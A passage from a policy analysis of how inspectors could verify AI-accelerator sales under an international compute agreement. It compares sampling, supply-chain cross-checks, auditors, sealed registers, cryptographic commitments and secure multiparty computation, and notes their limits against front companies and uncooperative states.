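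The chance of catching diversion also depends on whether the inspector samples orders or individual chips. Suppose state X's 460,000 chips arrived in 2,000 orders, and the missing 20,000 came in two of them: 8,000 for Northgate and 12,000 for Eastmere, the front companies in the earlier example. A random sample of 60 orders would include either of those orders only about 6 percent of the time. A random sample of 60 chips would include at least one missing chip about 93 percent of the time, because 4.3 percent of the chips are missing. That chip would lead the inspector to a buyer with thousands more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a data centre for frontier training needs so many chips.

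If there were several vendors, the inspector would have to divide the 60 draws among them in proportion to their sales. State X would have legitimately re-exported about four of the chips drawn, and one or two would be out of service, so a mismatch would only be a reason to ask questions. The inspector would also see the names of up to 60 buyers, most of them innocent.

### A sale that nobody entered

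Sampling the list can't reveal a sale that the vendor left off, and neither can checking every entry. To detect the omission, the inspector has to start with evidence of the sale from someone else and look for the matching entry.

Export filings are the easiest place to start. Avellar and Grunewald, in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggest that the US government automatically compare exporters' customer checks with their licences and shipment filings. The system would flag any large customer for whom the exporter had submitted no check. This would catch an exporter that reported a sale truthfully to customs but hid it from the inspector. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a broader check, in which inspectors would compare a chip registry with factory output logs, shipping papers and large buyers' purchase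 data.

Foundry output can also reveal sales missing from customs data. If a foundry delivered enough processors for a million accelerators and the designer can account for only 900,000, the other 100,000 need an explanation. Inspectors can run a second check on high-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators need. It comes in stacks of chips mounted beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. An Nvidia H100 uses five stacks.

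Suppose a designer reports making a million accelerators of this type in a year, but the memory makers delivered 5.4 million stacks, enough for 1,080,000. The packaging plant still has enough stacks for 40,000 accelerators and says it spoiled 2 percent of the deliveries, enough for another 21,600.

1,080,000 − 40,000 − 21,600 − 1,000,000 = 18,400 accelerators unexplained

If the plant had really spoiled 4 percent, there would be no gap. The inspector would need accurate figures for manufacturing losses, which companies guard closely. Foundry counts have the same weakness. Both tests are much more likely to reveal 200,000 hidden accelerators than 20,000, and neither helps if an uncooperative state makes both the processors and the memory.

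Employees may know about a smaller omission, since hiding an order of 8,000 accelerators would probably involve people in sales, accounts and the warehouse. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate ways to detect violations, but consider it unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many employees know and how loyal they are. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill described in an IAPS *Issue Brief*, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fine when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

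### An auditor who certifies the total

An independent auditor could read all the vendor's sales records and give the inspector only the result. The auditor would compare invoices with payments, shipping papers and stock, and check the consignees against state X's register. The auditor would then sign a certificate showing, for example, that the vendor sent 300,000 accelerators to state X, of which 20,000 went to two undeclared buyers. The inspector could then ask the vendor's government for the two names.

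In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a March 2026 IAPS proposal, Grunewald and Onni Aarne suggest that importers of certain controlled goods hire and pay auditors accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The auditors could be large accounting firms or testing companies such as SGS. For AI chips, they would mainly make random visits to data centres to check that the chips were still there. These visits would complement an audit of the vendor's books, which can't show whether a chip has moved since delivery.

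The proposal estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This assumes auditors visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. For the 460,000 chips shipped to state X, that comes to about 32 inspections a month and $1.2 million a year.

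These figures imply about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre. But even at $15,000 per inspection, the annual cost would be about 0.025 percent of the chips' price. Grunewald also estimates, with high uncertainty, that the bureau would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to 14 people to run it. The bureau makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia combined.

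Auditor independence is a bigger problem than cost, because a company that pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Under the IAPS proposal, the bureau would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. That should deter auditors from skipping visits, but they could still follow the plan without checking carefully.

Evidence from other industries suggests this worry is justified. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand found auditors for its suppliers' factories, and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors were far less likely to falsely report polluting factories as compliant when a central fund paid them and the factories couldn't choose them. A chip agreement could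 do the same by charging vendors a fee, letting the international body assign the auditors, and having a second team repeat some of the checks.

### A register that opens for one question

A sealed register would hold every vendor's records but answer only approved questions:

1. Vendors encrypt their shipment records and deposit them.
2. The vendor's national authority and the international body each hold part of the key, so neither can open the records alone.
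3. The inspector submits a written question with a reason.
4. If both key holders approve, the system returns the answer and keeps a log of the question.

For state X, the inspector could ask which consignees received more than 500 accelerators but don't appear in the national register. The answer would be Northgate, with 8,000, and Eastmere, with 12,000. This is the only design that gives the inspector all the names needed and no others.

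The register needs limits on the number and detail of questions, because an inspector who asked enough narrow ones could reconstruct the whole customer list. A government could also refuse to approve a question about its own violation. And the register would be an obvious target for spies, who would get every vendor's records if they stole both parts of the key.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre with hardware and software that rival states have checked together, so that it can process secret data without revealing it. They designed it for checking AI development, but it could also run a sales register. Building it would take serious investment, and governments could start collecting national totals much sooner.

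### Fingerprints of records

Cryptography can remove the need to deposit the records. One method is a commitment, which fixes a record's contents on a certain date without revealing them. The vendor puts the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the record, but if anyone later changes 8,000 accelerators to 7,000, the record will no longer match the string.

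A rival could still uncover a record by guessing its contents and comparing fingerprints. With 1,000 possible customers, 365 dates, 20 models and quantities up to 100,000, there are 730 billion possible records. A graphics card that computes billions of fingerprints a second could try them all in minutes. The vendor prevents this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before computing the fingerprint. To open the commitment, the vendor shows the inspector the record and the salt, and the inspector recomputes the fingerprint. If the vendor makes a separate commitment for each field, it can reveal the quantity and keep the price hidden.

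*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a system for North Korea's nuclear sites. North Korea would combine the fingerprints in pairs, then keep pairing the results until one fingerprint covered the whole declaration. It could later open one entry without exposing the others. The declaration has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map, although the country probably has only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States named a suspicious location, North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there.

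A chip vendor could fingerprint its sales records, with one entry for each serial number. An inspector who found an unfamiliar accelerator in state X would send its serial number to the vendor, which would have to reveal the matching entry. If the entry were empty, the inspector would know the vendor had left out a sale, and the vendor couldn't fill it in afterwards. The inspector couldn't learn anything about the 20,000 missing chips from the fingerprints alone, but the fingerprints would stop the vendor or its government from rewriting the records once inspectors started asking questions.

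*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes linking each warhead's successive cryptographic commitments in a chain, so that nobody can alter its history later. It also proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an inventory obeys a treaty's rules without revealing the inventory. No treaty in force appears to use either method.

### Adding sales without pooling them

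Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. In the simplest version, each vendor adds a large random number to its sales figure, then sends the masked figure to the inspector and the random number to a separate office.

| Vendor | Chips sent to state X | Random number | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 7,412,000 | 7,712,000 |
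| B | 100,000 | 2,905,000 | 3,005,000 |
| C | 60,000 | 5,183,000 | 5,243,000 |
| Total | 460,000 | 15,500,000 | 15,960,000 |

The office tells the inspector only the sum of the random numbers. The inspector subtracts 15,500,000 from 15,960,000 and gets 460,000, which is enough to find the gap without learning what any one vendor sold. A real system would use much larger random numbers so that the masked figures revealed nothing about each vendor's sales. The inspector and the office could still work out those sales by combining their records, so they shouldn't answer to the same government.

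Employers in Boston have used this method to measure pay gaps. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains that companies mask their pay totals with random numbers and send the masked totals to the university, while an independent third party adds up the random numbers. More than 200 employers joined voluntarily, according to Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025). Massachusetts still passed a law in 2024 requiring larger employers to report pay data, which suggests that strong privacy doesn't persuade everyone to take part.

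The Boston system also adds a small random error to protect individual companies, as Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* describes. An error of a few hundred chips in a published total wouldn't hide a gap of 20,000 chips, but two dominant buyers could still estimate each other's purchases from that total.

Secure computation can do more than add numbers. In January 2008, for example, Danish farmers used it in an auction to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. The farmers didn't want Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the beets, to run the auction, because it could have used their bids against them in price negotiations. Danisco wouldn't accept an auction without its involvement, and hiring a consulting firm would have been expensive.

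Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe the solution in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of three computers, and none of them could read the bids. Together the computers compared supply and demand at up to 4,000 possible prices and found the price at which the two roughly balanced. The auction had 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tonnes of production rights changed hands. The computers were ordinary laptops, so computing power shouldn't be an obstacle to a chip count.

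A similar system could compare vendors' serial numbers with state X's register and reveal only how many were missing. However, the Danish designers didn't protect the auction against cheating bidders, because the farmers wanted it to work, whereas a vendor that is hiding chips wants the count to be wrong. If vendor A entered 280,000 instead of 300,000, the system would add the figures correctly but show no gap.

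To prevent this, vendor A could first commit to its individual records and then prove that its figure matched them. The inspector would open a random sample of the records to check that they were true, and use foundry and memory data to look for missing ones. Cryptography would keep the sales file confidential during the count, but the inspector would still need evidence from outside the file.

### The designs and the five obstacles

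| Design | Trade secrets | Contracts | Competition law | Personal data | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | Safe unless one buyer dominates | A reporting law satisfies most clauses | Low risk while totals stay confidential | Company staff's names stay at home | Each state compels its own vendors |
| Masked inspection | Hides prices but shows some customers | Needs a law that gives the inspector access | Low risk | Hides most people's names | Needs the host state's consent |
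| Certified total | Only the auditor sees the file | Needs consent or a law unless the clause allows such audits | Risky if an auditor passes data between rivals | The auditor needs a legal basis | The host state can block the certificate |
| Sealed register | A break-in could expose everything | Needs a law that requires the deposit | Risky if vendors can ask questions | Codes help, but some answers need names | Some states may forbid storage abroad |
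| Cryptography | Reveals only the result and any opened records | Still needs consent or a law | A published total can expose a rival's purchases | Fingerprints of names may count as personal data | Can't include a vendor whose state refuses |

Every design still needs a law or the customers' consent. Even a masked figure might breach the Cerebras contract if Cerebras volunteered it. Once a law requires the report, the technical protections matter more for trade secrets, because they limit what an inspector could leak.

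Keeping the records in the vendor's country also leaves part of the jurisdiction problem unsolved. Masked inspection and secure computation both avoid sending the sales file abroad, but the inspector still needs to take the result home. A government that considers the number of its AI chips a state secret would object to sharing even the total.

### Front companies and absent states

All five designs can accurately record a sale to a false customer. TSMC's sales file could have been complete, with a correct total and valid fingerprints, while its dies were ending up in Huawei accelerators. According to IAPS, the violation was discovered only when an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip and found that TSMC had made it.

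More paperwork doesn't necessarily help. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates are the buyer's own claims, and that a buyer who plans to divert the goods won't admit it. Company registers and bank records can reveal some front companies, but only if the real owner has left a trace in them.

Physical checks can establish where the chips are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner that had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to deliver them in time. But if Northgate kept its 8,000 accelerators in state X and let the army use them, it could deliver any chip on request, and the check would miss the military use. Inspectors can also be deceived during site visits. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as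 an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

The designs fail more completely if a state refuses to let its vendors take part. Without Huawei's figures, for example, the inspector would have nothing to sample and no fingerprints to open, and the joint total would leave out Huawei's sales. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that other states could presume the refusal hides a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This gives members a reason to respond, but they would still have to estimate how many chips the state has from its imports of memory and chipmaking machines, and the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 20,000 chips.
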